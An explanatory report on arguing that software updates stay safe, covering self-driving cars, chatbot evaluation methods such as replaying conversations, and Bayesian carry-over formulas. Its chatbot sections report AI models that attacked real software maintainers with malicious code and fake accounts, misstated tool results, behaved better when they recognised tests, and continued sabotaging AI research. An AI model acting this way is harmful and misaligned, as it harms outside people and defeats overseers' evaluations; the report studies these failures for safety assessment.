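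The report includes one result from before the launch, when Aurora simulated fatal crashes involving human-driven trucks on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In the 29 cases where its software could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, the simulation showed no collision. A developer can keep such a result current by rerunning the test on every release, though the result is only as reliable as the reconstruction. Like Waymo, Aurora describes its process without publishing the pass marks.

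Torc, another self-driving truck company, treats updates as inevitable and requires a third party to endorse its safety case before its trucks may drive without a human. Tesla's public case rests more on results, such as its collision figures and the improvement it claims for version 15. These results don't explain how the company decides that a release is ready.

### What can an outsider check?

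Outsiders can check the reasoning in Waymo's papers and compare its reported crashes with those of human drivers, but they can't check the most important judgement after an update, that a particular release will drive as well as the earlier ones. Webb and colleagues describe the specific test scenarios and metrics as proprietary. The 2025 guidelines also leave out the targets, the predicted crash rates and the decisions about which old data remain relevant. An independent assessor of the kind Torc uses could examine such material, but the public would still have to trust the assessor.

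Waymo could make its argument much easier to test by publishing its predicted crash rate before each release and the observed rate afterwards. Predictions that stayed accurate through dozens of software changes would also be the best available reply to Mobileye's objection. The nearest public comparison is a poor substitute. The 47 real and simulated collisions in Waymo's 2020 data amount to fewer than 8 per million miles, while its first million miles without a human in the car produced 20 collisions, none with a reported injury. The gap doesn't show that Waymo's predictions were wrong, because the software and driving conditions differed and Waymo never offered the first figure as a forecast of the second.

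## How do chatbot developers argue that a new model is as safe as the last?

Waymo keeps its predicted crash rates private, but OpenAI has published similar forecasts for a chatbot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then checked the forecasts against real conversations. Developers more often make the case for a new model in a system card, a document describing the tests they ran before release.

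### What system cards compare

OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and its system cards report the share of replies that are unsafe. The share rose from 2.1% for GPT-5.2 to 5.7% for GPT-5.4 on prompts about hate, but fell from 4.7% to 1.3% on prompts about self-harm. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 in six of nine categories, better in two and the same in one. OpenAI still released it in March 2026, so it evidently doesn't require a new model to match the old one in every category.

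In its system cards, Anthropic also judges the overall level of risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, rates the danger that the model acts against its developer's intentions (alignment risk) as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Like Waymo's pass mark, this standard can allow the release of a model that is riskier than its predecessor.

A developer can also rely on its assessment of a different model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It adds that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. The implied argument is that if a stronger model is safe enough, a weaker one with no new bad tendencies is too. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude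 Mythos Preview had listed "Experience with prior models" among its evidence.

The argument that a new model is as safe as the last depends on how well the developer understands the earlier one. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, it reported that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to Opus 4.8's. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world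 harm resulted.

AISI then built simulated exercises to compare models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, against 8% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for Opus 5. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 could still have had similar overall scores in Anthropic's assessment, because an average over many behaviours can stay level while one of them gets much worse. On this test, Anthropic was right that Opus 5 was no worse than the model it relied on for comparison, but that model was riskier than the company had thought. AISI had switched off safeguards that remain on for Fable 5's users.

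OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page presented Astra as the world's best-aligned model. In its safety overview, OpenAI wrote that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from people who deliberately try to provoke bad replies. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Both findings can be true, since refusing a harmful request is different from staying within limits during a long task. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later expanded its section on limitations, noting that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

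Later that month, OpenAI covered GPT-6.1 Sol in an addendum to Astra's card instead of a separate card. The addendum, cited in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), includes a forecast of misbehaviour from OpenAI's internal coding traffic. An addendum makes sense when most of the earlier assessment still applies, but a small change in version number doesn't show that it does.

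### Do fixed tests track what happens in use?

OpenAI tests each new model on difficult prompts that it also gave to earlier models, so the prompts serve as a regression test. Williams and colleagues compared changes in scores on these prompts with changes observed in real use. The table shows five of their 27 comparisons, chosen to illustrate how far the two can differ.

| Update | Kind of reply | Unsafe on difficult prompts | Rate in use, per 100,000 replies |
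|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to 5.1 | Help with violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

In 13 of the 27 comparisons, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult prompts indicated the right direction in seven of those 13. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not register any change. Excluding those three, the prompts indicated the right direction in seven of ten comparisons.

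The choice of prompts probably explains part of this. Earlier models failed on these prompts, so they are useful for checking whether an update removed old failures (R) but poor for finding situations where only the new model fails (N). The size of a change is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.2's share of unsafe responses on hate prompts was less than a seventh of GPT-5.1's, but the rate in actual use only halved.

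Difficult prompts can expose severe failures that a random sample of conversations would almost never contain. But they are weak evidence that a new model will misbehave no more often than the old one in ordinary use.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues try to measure ordinary use directly by replaying it. OpenAI calls the method Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps everything up to and including each message and removes the old model's reply and all that followed.
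2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another model grades every reply for each known misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share that it marks as bad is the forecast for the new model, and the same grading of the old model's replies gives the rate to compare it with.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and checks the forecast.

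The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts before the release. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before they looked at the results. The table shows some of the outcomes, again per 100,000 replies.

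| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

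Replay was most accurate in the first row, where it predicted the tripling of false statements about tools almost exactly. Its worst result is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it tripled.

Replay was right about 12 of the 13 large changes, while the difficult prompts were right about seven. But Williams and colleagues also compared replay with a simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. Replay came closer for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours and was no better overall on the statistical test the researchers had chosen in advance. Based on the published rates, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 with either method. Replay did better on the 11 misbehaviours whose rates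 changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer for eight of them.

The simpler forecast is the old model's rates carried over unchanged, so this comparison is one of the few direct measurements of how well a chatbot's record predicts its behaviour after an update. For a typical misbehaviour, the old rate was a fairly good predictor. However, 13 of the 20 rates rose, a few only slightly but some two- to fivefold. The largest rise, for extremism, starts from a GPT-5.2 rate based on about two flagged replies. A developer that had promised to keep false statements about tools below 100 per 100,000 replies would have met that target with GPT-5.2 but exceeded it by a factor of two with GPT-5.4, and only the replay would have given a warning.

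These figures also depend on the graders. If a grader misses the same kinds of bad reply before and after release, the forecast can look accurate even though both numbers are too low. Several of the graders read the model's private reasoning, for example to find claims the model had marked as false, and would work less well on a model whose reasoning was harder to follow.

OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders can't repeat this work with ChatGPT's own conversations, because they are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using ChatGPT's conversations. The WildChat replays identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough to settle a dispute with a developer.

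### Looking for faults that nobody listed

The third step matters because a forecast can cover only the misbehaviours on its list. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, before OpenAI was tracking it. The researchers later ran their audit on a replay for that model and detected the problem, so they conclude that the method would have exposed it before release. But it is the only new misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT during the period, and it was fairly common, so this one success is weak evidence that the audit can find rarer ones.

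The number of conversations in an audit limits how rare a misbehaviour it can reliably detect. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 of its conversations and found no new type of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would catch any type that occurred at least ten times. A type that occurs in about one in 35,000 conversations would be expected to appear 20 times in a sample of this size, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. The researchers allowed for up to ten unknown types, which brings the total chance of missing one to no more than 5%. The audit could have missed types rarer than about one in 35,000 conversations.

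Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing even one case. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 120 times a week.

Developers can also look for differences with an A/B test, in which they give the old version to some users and the new version to others over the same weeks and compare the results. This avoids a weakness of before-and-after comparisons, since behaviour also drifts while the model stays the same. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, and in an A/B test they would affect both groups if the developer made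 them for both.

An A/B test needs large groups to detect rare misbehaviour, but a popular chatbot has enough users to supply them. Each group would need roughly 800,000 replies for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 bad replies per 100,000. Choosing the right measure is harder. Users liked OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update in a small trial, but the company withdrew it in 2025. Unlike a replay, an A/B test also exposes real people to the new model's faults.

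### When the recording no longer fits

Mobileye's objection to testing a new planner on recorded drives also applies to conversations. A recorded conversation matches what would happen with the new model only until the first reply that the new model would have written differently. Suppose the old model raised doubts about someone's business plan, and the person came back with a more cautious one. A flattering new model might have encouraged the person to quit their job, and they would then have asked how to resign. That question isn't in the recording, so replaying it doesn't test how the new model would answer.

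Williams and colleagues estimated how much error in ordinary chat comes from testing a new model on conversations people had with the old one. They replayed GPT-5.4 on people's conversations with GPT-5.2, and again on people's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The two results never differed by more than a factor of about 2.5. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the replay software and the real product. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause. In early experiments, simulating several turns of conversation instead of one brought no clear improvement.

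That result is reassuring for an update from one GPT-5 model to the next. It may not apply to a new model with a very different manner or new abilities, because people would start asking it for things that don't appear in old conversations.

The problem is worse for agents, which carry out long tasks by using tools. An agent may take hundreds of actions, such as editing files or sending requests over a network, and each action can change what the agent sees next. If a new model had a 2% chance of leaving the recorded path at each step, only 13% of 100-step tasks would match the recording to the end. Letting the new model act on live systems would solve this, but the test could then cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast.

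OpenAI has another model simulate the responses that tools would give the new model. The researchers used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had worked with Codex, its coding agent. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A separate model then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to identify the real one. Without the extra material, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing. This shows that the simulated sessions looked real to a model, but not that the simulator responded as the real systems would have. The original session also helps the simulator less when the new model acts very differently from the way the agent did in that session.

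### What if the new model recognises the test?

Comparisons between versions assume that a test measures the same thing each time. That assumption fails if newer models are better at telling that they are in a test and behave better when they can. Let r be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, a its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't, and b its rate when it does:

observed rate = (1 − r) × a + r × b

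Suppose two versions of a model both misbehave 10% of the time when they don't recognise that they are being tested, and never when they do. If the old version recognises the test in 20% of runs and the new one in 80%, testers would see misbehaviour in 8% of the old version's runs and 2% of the new one's. The new version would look four times as safe, even though both behave the same way when they don't recognise a test.

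Most tests are easy for a model to distinguish from real conversations. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each group of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Replay therefore largely avoids detection in chat, which may be its greatest advantage over a fixed test.

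A model that can recognise a test may not think about it unprompted, and it may recognise one without mentioning it. In tests of whether a model would scheme against its developer, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a safety test in 27% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Newer models don't always make such remarks more often. GPT-5.4 made them less often in real use than GPT-5.2, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer of them than the older Sonnet 4.5.

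### AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 incident

AISI's investigation of the Mythos 5 incident, published in October 2026, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model behaves better or is better at recognising its situation. The first experiment replayed an agentic task. During long tasks, software regularly replaces the history with a summary so that the model has room to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, added up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the model was on the real internet, and let different models continue. A simulator with no internet access supplied the responses.

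With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the summary also told it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Opus 5.5, a later model, never continued. Yet when asked directly, Mythos 5 often gave the right answer, saying that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. A regression test made only of questions could therefore give two models the same score even if one was far more dangerous as an agent.

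In the second experiment, eight models attempted 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, several times each.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
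| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the fall in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the fall.

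The formula above gives a rough estimate of how often Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise the test for recognition alone to bring the attack rate down from 60% to 0.3%. If it attacked as often as Mythos 5 when it didn't recognise the test, and never attacked when it did, it would have to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs. That seems high, so training probably accounts for part of the fall. But the calculation can't rule out recognition as the whole explanation, because nobody can count the runs in which a model recognises the test but its output doesn't mention it.

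For OpenAI's models, recognising that a test is fake may distort the comparison in the opposite direction. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the tools' responses as fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for GPT-5.5. A model may attack more readily when it treats its target as imaginary, so Astra's 32% could be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously, because models can be wrong about what is real. Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as simulated, and OpenAI has found similar reasoning in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

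The last column of the table also shows that a low score can partly reflect what a model was unable to do, and that part is not evidence that a more capable model will be safe. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, which a more capable successor might overcome. Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% might have been higher if it had been able to continue.

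AISI has also tested whether models will continue sabotaging AI research when the sabotage has already begun. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6, while Opus 4.7 never did. None of the models started sabotage unprompted, so a test for unprompted sabotage alone would have shown no difference between them.

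## How much old evidence can probability theory carry over?

Conservative Bayesian inference can provide a formula for how much an old record should count, which the developers' published methods lack. Researchers at City, University of London, developed it with colleagues at other British universities for systems that should almost never fail, such as nuclear shutdown software and driverless cars. For an update, the calculation requires a value for φ, the confidence in improvement, and the result depends heavily on that value.

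### The calculation for one version

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives a probability to every failure rate a system might have. Each mile without a failure then makes high rates less probable and low rates more probable. The hard part is choosing the prior, because few assessors could defend a probability for every possible rate. If a record contains no failures, two assessors with different priors can draw very different conclusions from the same miles.

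Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few beliefs, and finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with them would give. For a car that doesn't change, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use three main inputs:

- p is the death rate that the car must not exceed. In their example it is the human rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.
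- ε is a much stricter goal that the engineers aim for, here one hundredth of p.
- θ is the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car meets the goal ε.

An assessor might base θ on simulations, on checks of a simple safety subsystem, or on how often similar systems turned out as well as their developers had hoped.

In the worst case, the car's rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and just above p with probability 1 − θ. A much more dangerous car would soon reveal itself by causing deaths, so a car just above the limit is the hardest to rule out. After n miles without a death, the guaranteed confidence that the car meets p is

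θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after 69 million miles with θ = 0.9 and after 476 million with θ = 0.1. RAND's 275 million lies between the two, although its 95% has a different meaning. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has expressed no belief about rates below ε.

### Adding a second version

Suppose version A has driven a miles without a death, and its developer replaces it with version B, which drives b miles without a death. The assessor keeps θ as a belief about A and adds φ, the probability that B is no less safe than A. The calculation also uses p₀, the lowest death rate any car could reach, which is above zero because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is. Zhao and colleagues set p₀ at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile.

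They prove that the worst case then consists of three possibilities. Each has a weight before any driving, and that weight is multiplied by the chance of seeing the two records if that possibility were true.

| Possibility | Rate of A | Rate of B | Weight before driving | Weight after driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | ε | ε | φ + θ − 1 | G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵃ⁺ᵇ |
| Both bad | p | p | 1 − θ | H = (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵇ |
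| Only B bad | p₀ | p | 1 − φ | K = (1 − φ)(1 − p₀)ᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ |

A rate of p in the table means just above the limit. The guaranteed confidence that B meets the limit is

G / (G + H + K)

The assessor has a doubt of 1 − θ about A's goal and a doubt of 1 − φ about the update. In the worst case, these doubts never overlap, which leaves a confidence of φ + θ − 1 that both versions are good. If φ is no larger than 1 − θ, the guaranteed confidence is zero.

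Miles without a death reduce H, whichever version drives them. But A's miles hardly reduce K, because we would expect a nearly perfect A to have a clean record. Only B's own miles count against the possibility that B alone is bad. The critics of carry-over make the same point when they say that an old record can't reveal a fault that the update introduced.

### What a little doubt costs

Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to a version A that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence when θ = 0.9. If φ = 1, K vanishes, A's miles count as if B had driven them, and B needs no new miles. If φ = 0.99, B needs about 19 million miles of its own. If φ = 0.8, the paper reports that B needs around 170 million, but the formula gives 177 million.

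The case φ = 0.95 shows how the calculation works. Before B has driven at all,

G = 0.85 × 0.9925 = 0.8436

H = 0.10 × 0.4714 = 0.0471

K = 0.05

The confidence in B is therefore 0.8436 / 0.9407, or 89.7%. To reach 95%, G has to be 19 times as large as H and K together, and so far it is 8.685 times as large. Driving b miles without a death multiplies that ratio by e raised to the power (p − ε)b, so

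b = ln(19 / 8.685) / (p − ε) = 0.783 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 73 million

So B needs slightly more miles than A did, even though the assessor is 95% sure that B is no less safe.

The formula can also be used to calculate the carry-over. If A had driven no miles but the assessor held the same beliefs, B would need 112 million miles instead of 73 million. A's 69 million miles therefore reduce the miles B needs by about 39 million, or 57% of the miles A drove. The table gives the carry-over for other values of φ.

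| φ | Miles B needs if A has none | Miles B needs after A's 69 million | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 million | 0 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 79 million | 19 million | 87% |
| 0.95 | 112 million | 73 million | 57% |
| 0.9 | 144 million | 117 million | 40% |
| 0.8 | 194 million | 177 million | 25% |

With 5% doubt about the update, more than two fifths of the old record no longer counts as evidence, and with 20% doubt, three quarters of it no longer counts.

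With φ = 0.95, B needs 73 million miles, whereas A needed only 69 million starting from scratch. Zhao and colleagues explain that A's assessment began with 90% confidence in a very strict goal, while B's begins only with the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. If the assessor is also 90% confident that B meets the strict goal, a formula from Salako and colleagues reduces B's requirement to about 47 million miles, less than B would need without A's record. Independent evidence about B, such as tests of the new software, can therefore substantially reduce the mileage B needs, even when A's record is long.

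### Why can a better old record lower confidence?

Under these assumptions, extra miles that A drives safely help B only up to a point. The next table uses the same inputs with φ = 0.95 and varies A's record.

| Miles by A without a death | Guaranteed confidence in B before it drives | Miles B needs for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 112 million |
| 69 million | 89.7% | 73 million |
| 275 million | 93.8% | 22 million |
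| 485 million | 94.1% | 16 million |
| 10 billion | 85.1% | 111 million |
| 50 billion | 6.8% | 515 million |

A car that exactly met the goal ε would cause about five deaths in 50 billion miles. If A has caused none in that distance, it is probably safer than the goal. But of the three possibilities in the worst case, A is safer than the goal only in the one where B is bad. A's excellent record therefore makes a bad B more probable, which Zhao and colleagues call a case of "too good to be true".

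The decline starts only after 485 million miles in this example, well beyond Waymo's 271.3 million, so it has little practical importance for robotaxis yet. But it shows that the worst case includes a strange belief, that if A is extremely good, B must be just bad enough to miss its target. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object because experience wouldn't normally support this belief, but nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. When the worst case is absurd, they suggest checking whether the assessor has left out something the evidence supports.

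### Improvement however good the old version was

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, add such a belief, which they call unconditional improvement. It holds if B is at least as safe as A with probability φ, whatever A's true failure rate is. The earlier condition required φ only on average over A's possible rates, so in the worst case all the doubt could fall where A is nearly perfect. Unconditional improvement spreads the doubt evenly across those rates, so evidence that A is excellent also suggests that B is excellent. In their numerical examples, confidence in B rises steadily with A's record.

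Whether an assessor may assume this depends on the update. The assumption is reasonable for a change that fixes a known weakness, where an analysis of both designs shows that the new one is safer and the only doubt is whether the analysis contains a mistake. It doesn't follow from the observation that systems built with better methods usually beat systems built with worse ones, because an exceptionally good A may well be better than a typical B. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also point out that developers sometimes change a car to improve its performance, which gives no reason to expect better safety. Retraining a driving network to give passengers a smoother ride is one example.

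As A's record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence in B approaches

φ(1 − ε)ᵇ / [φ(1 − ε)ᵇ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ᵇ]

Before B has driven, b = 0 and both powers equal 1, so the expression reduces to φ / (φ + 1 − φ) = φ. Even an endless failure-free record for A can therefore guarantee at most φ confidence in B. A regulator that wanted 95% confidence could in theory accept B without road tests if φ were at least 0.95 and A's record were long enough. If it wanted 99%, a φ of 0.95 would not be enough, however far A had driven.

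This limit has the same form as the formula for a single version, with φ in place of θ. After an endless record for A, B is like a brand-new car that an assessor thinks has probability φ of meeting the strict goal. With φ = 0.9, B would still need 69 million miles for 95% confidence, the same as A. With φ = 0.95, it would need about 153 million miles for 99% confidence. The old record helps when the assessor trusts the update more than they originally trusted the car. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues expect this to be common, because extra protection rarely makes a system less safe, while machine-learned systems often fail more than their developers would like.

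Salako and colleagues also note that under this assumption, failure-free miles by A do not change φ. An assessor can use a long record to establish how safe the old version was, but needs other evidence to judge whether the update did any harm.

### Can the old result serve as the new starting point?

A simpler method would be to use an assessor's probabilities for A's failure rate as the prior for B. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that this is too optimistic, even if B is certainly no worse than A.

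Safety here means the average probability that a system fails when it has to act, for example when a reactor needs to shut down. Suppose the assessor's prior for A has an average of about one failure in 1,000 such demands, and B then handles 100,000 demands without failing. If the assessor uses A's prior for B, B's average is now about 0.9 failures per 100,000 demands. If the assessor assumes only that B is no worse than A, the average could be as high as 2.6 per 100,000, nearly three times as high.

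The difference comes from the very high failure rates in A's prior. A run of successes soon rules these out, leaving mostly low ones. But if A had been very bad, the improvement might have made B only moderately bad, and a moderately bad system can handle many more demands before it fails.

Littlewood and colleagues also show that even a short record of successful tests can greatly reduce the worst-case estimate for B. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that A fails no more than once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that B is no worse. With no tests of B, its worst-case average probability of failure per demand is 11%, because it might fail every time. Ten successful tests cut this to 0.5%, and 1,000 cut it to about 0.1%. Further tests barely help, because the assessor has not stated any belief that A fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

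An assessor can get past this floor by giving some probability to A having no faults at all. B's worst-case average then keeps falling towards zero as B has more successes. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, apply this idea to systems that must run for a long time without an accident. The belief that A might be fault-free is defensible for a small shutdown program that engineers can check line by line, but it would be hard to defend for a neural network that has learned to drive.

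### A change of season

The most recent example of carry-over is in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a University of Warwick paper published in August 2026. It considers a car that stays in one city while winter turns to summer. It counts driving scenarios instead of miles and allows at most one failure per 1,000 scenarios. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones, a carry-over of 12%.

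The inputs are θ = 0.8 for each season and φ = 0.9. The paper bases φ on the share of difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, which falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. Those figures make it likely that summer is no more dangerous, but they don't determine whether φ should be 0.8, 0.9 or 0.97. After 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and the benefit levels off as the record grows.

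The exact figures need some caution because the paper omits its proof, and the formula that Salako and colleagues derived for what appear to be the same beliefs gives about 85%, not 89.9%. The example also changes only the driving environment, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. φ would be harder to justify for those updates, because no equivalent of a weather record shows how a retrained network differs from the old one.

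### Where could φ come from?

Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on this belief, although several industries rely on it informally. American regulators, for instance, can approve a medical device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Littlewood and colleagues suggest basing the number on the same two sources that Salako and colleagues use: the history of similar bug fixes and the addition of an independent safety monitor. For bug fixes, they argue that φ should be above 0.5, since programmers succeed more often than they do harm. They also mention analysis programs that examine a huge number of paths through the old and new code and estimate how often each version fails, though the doubt is then about whether the analysis program itself is right.

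Only the history of earlier changes applies readily to a retrained network. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 60 earlier updates without a decline in safety to support φ = 0.95, and about 300 to support 0.99. At one update every two weeks, 300 updates would take more than 11 years. Vehicles would also have to drive far enough with each update to reveal a decline. That isn't feasible for deaths, so the developer would have to use more common events, such as minor crashes, and assume that deaths follow the same pattern.

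A falling failure rate is not enough either. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted growth models, which extend a trend in failures into the future, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports. These models help with planning tests, but if the latest update breaks the trend, the forecast won't change until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues would accept such a model as a source of prior beliefs if its past predictions made with 99% confidence had proved right about 99% of the time, but note that researchers have rarely checked this.

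The definition of φ also causes trouble for routine updates. φ is the probability that B is at least as safe as A, so it excludes cases where B is only slightly less safe. If an update has no particular effect on safety, small random changes could make B slightly worse about half the time. φ should then be near 0.5, and the formula would allow very little carry-over even though nothing important had changed. An assessor could instead consider whether B is at most, say, twice as dangerous as A, which is much easier to satisfy. But that is a different condition, so someone would have to work out the worst case again.

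With so much room for judgement, a developer could pick the beliefs that give the answer it wants. Salako and colleagues call that unethical and dangerous, and insist that the assessor base these beliefs only on the evidence.

### When the old record contains failures

The formulas for two versions assume that neither has failed. Salako and colleagues defend this assumption for critical systems, where engineers normally fix the software after a failure and assess it again from scratch. They leave to future work the case where A has failed, and warn that a fresh assessment can be too optimistic if assessors ignore what they could learn from the failure, for example that the assumptions behind θ were wrong.

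For a single version, Zhao and colleagues do allow failures. With θ = 0.9, one death raises the number of miles needed to show that a car matches human drivers from 69 million to about 1.6 billion by their formula. RAND's method gives about 435 million with one death. Zhao and colleagues' figure is so high because, in the worst case, a car that meets its goal is now nearly perfect, with a rate of p₀. A death would be almost impossible for such a car, so one death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet the goal.

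The result therefore depends on p₀, which had almost no effect while the record was clean. If p₀ were 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, the requirement would fall to about 920 million miles. Few assessors could say with confidence which value is closer to the truth.

This limits the method to the rarest events. Waymo's record contains many injury crashes, so the two-version formulas can't carry the injury-crash evidence over to a new release. For events that common, a developer can rely more on the new version's own miles.

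### Does one failure rate describe all driving?

All these formulas give each version a single failure rate, as if every mile were equally risky. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that this simplification can make even conservative calculations too optimistic, because risk varies with weather, road and traffic.

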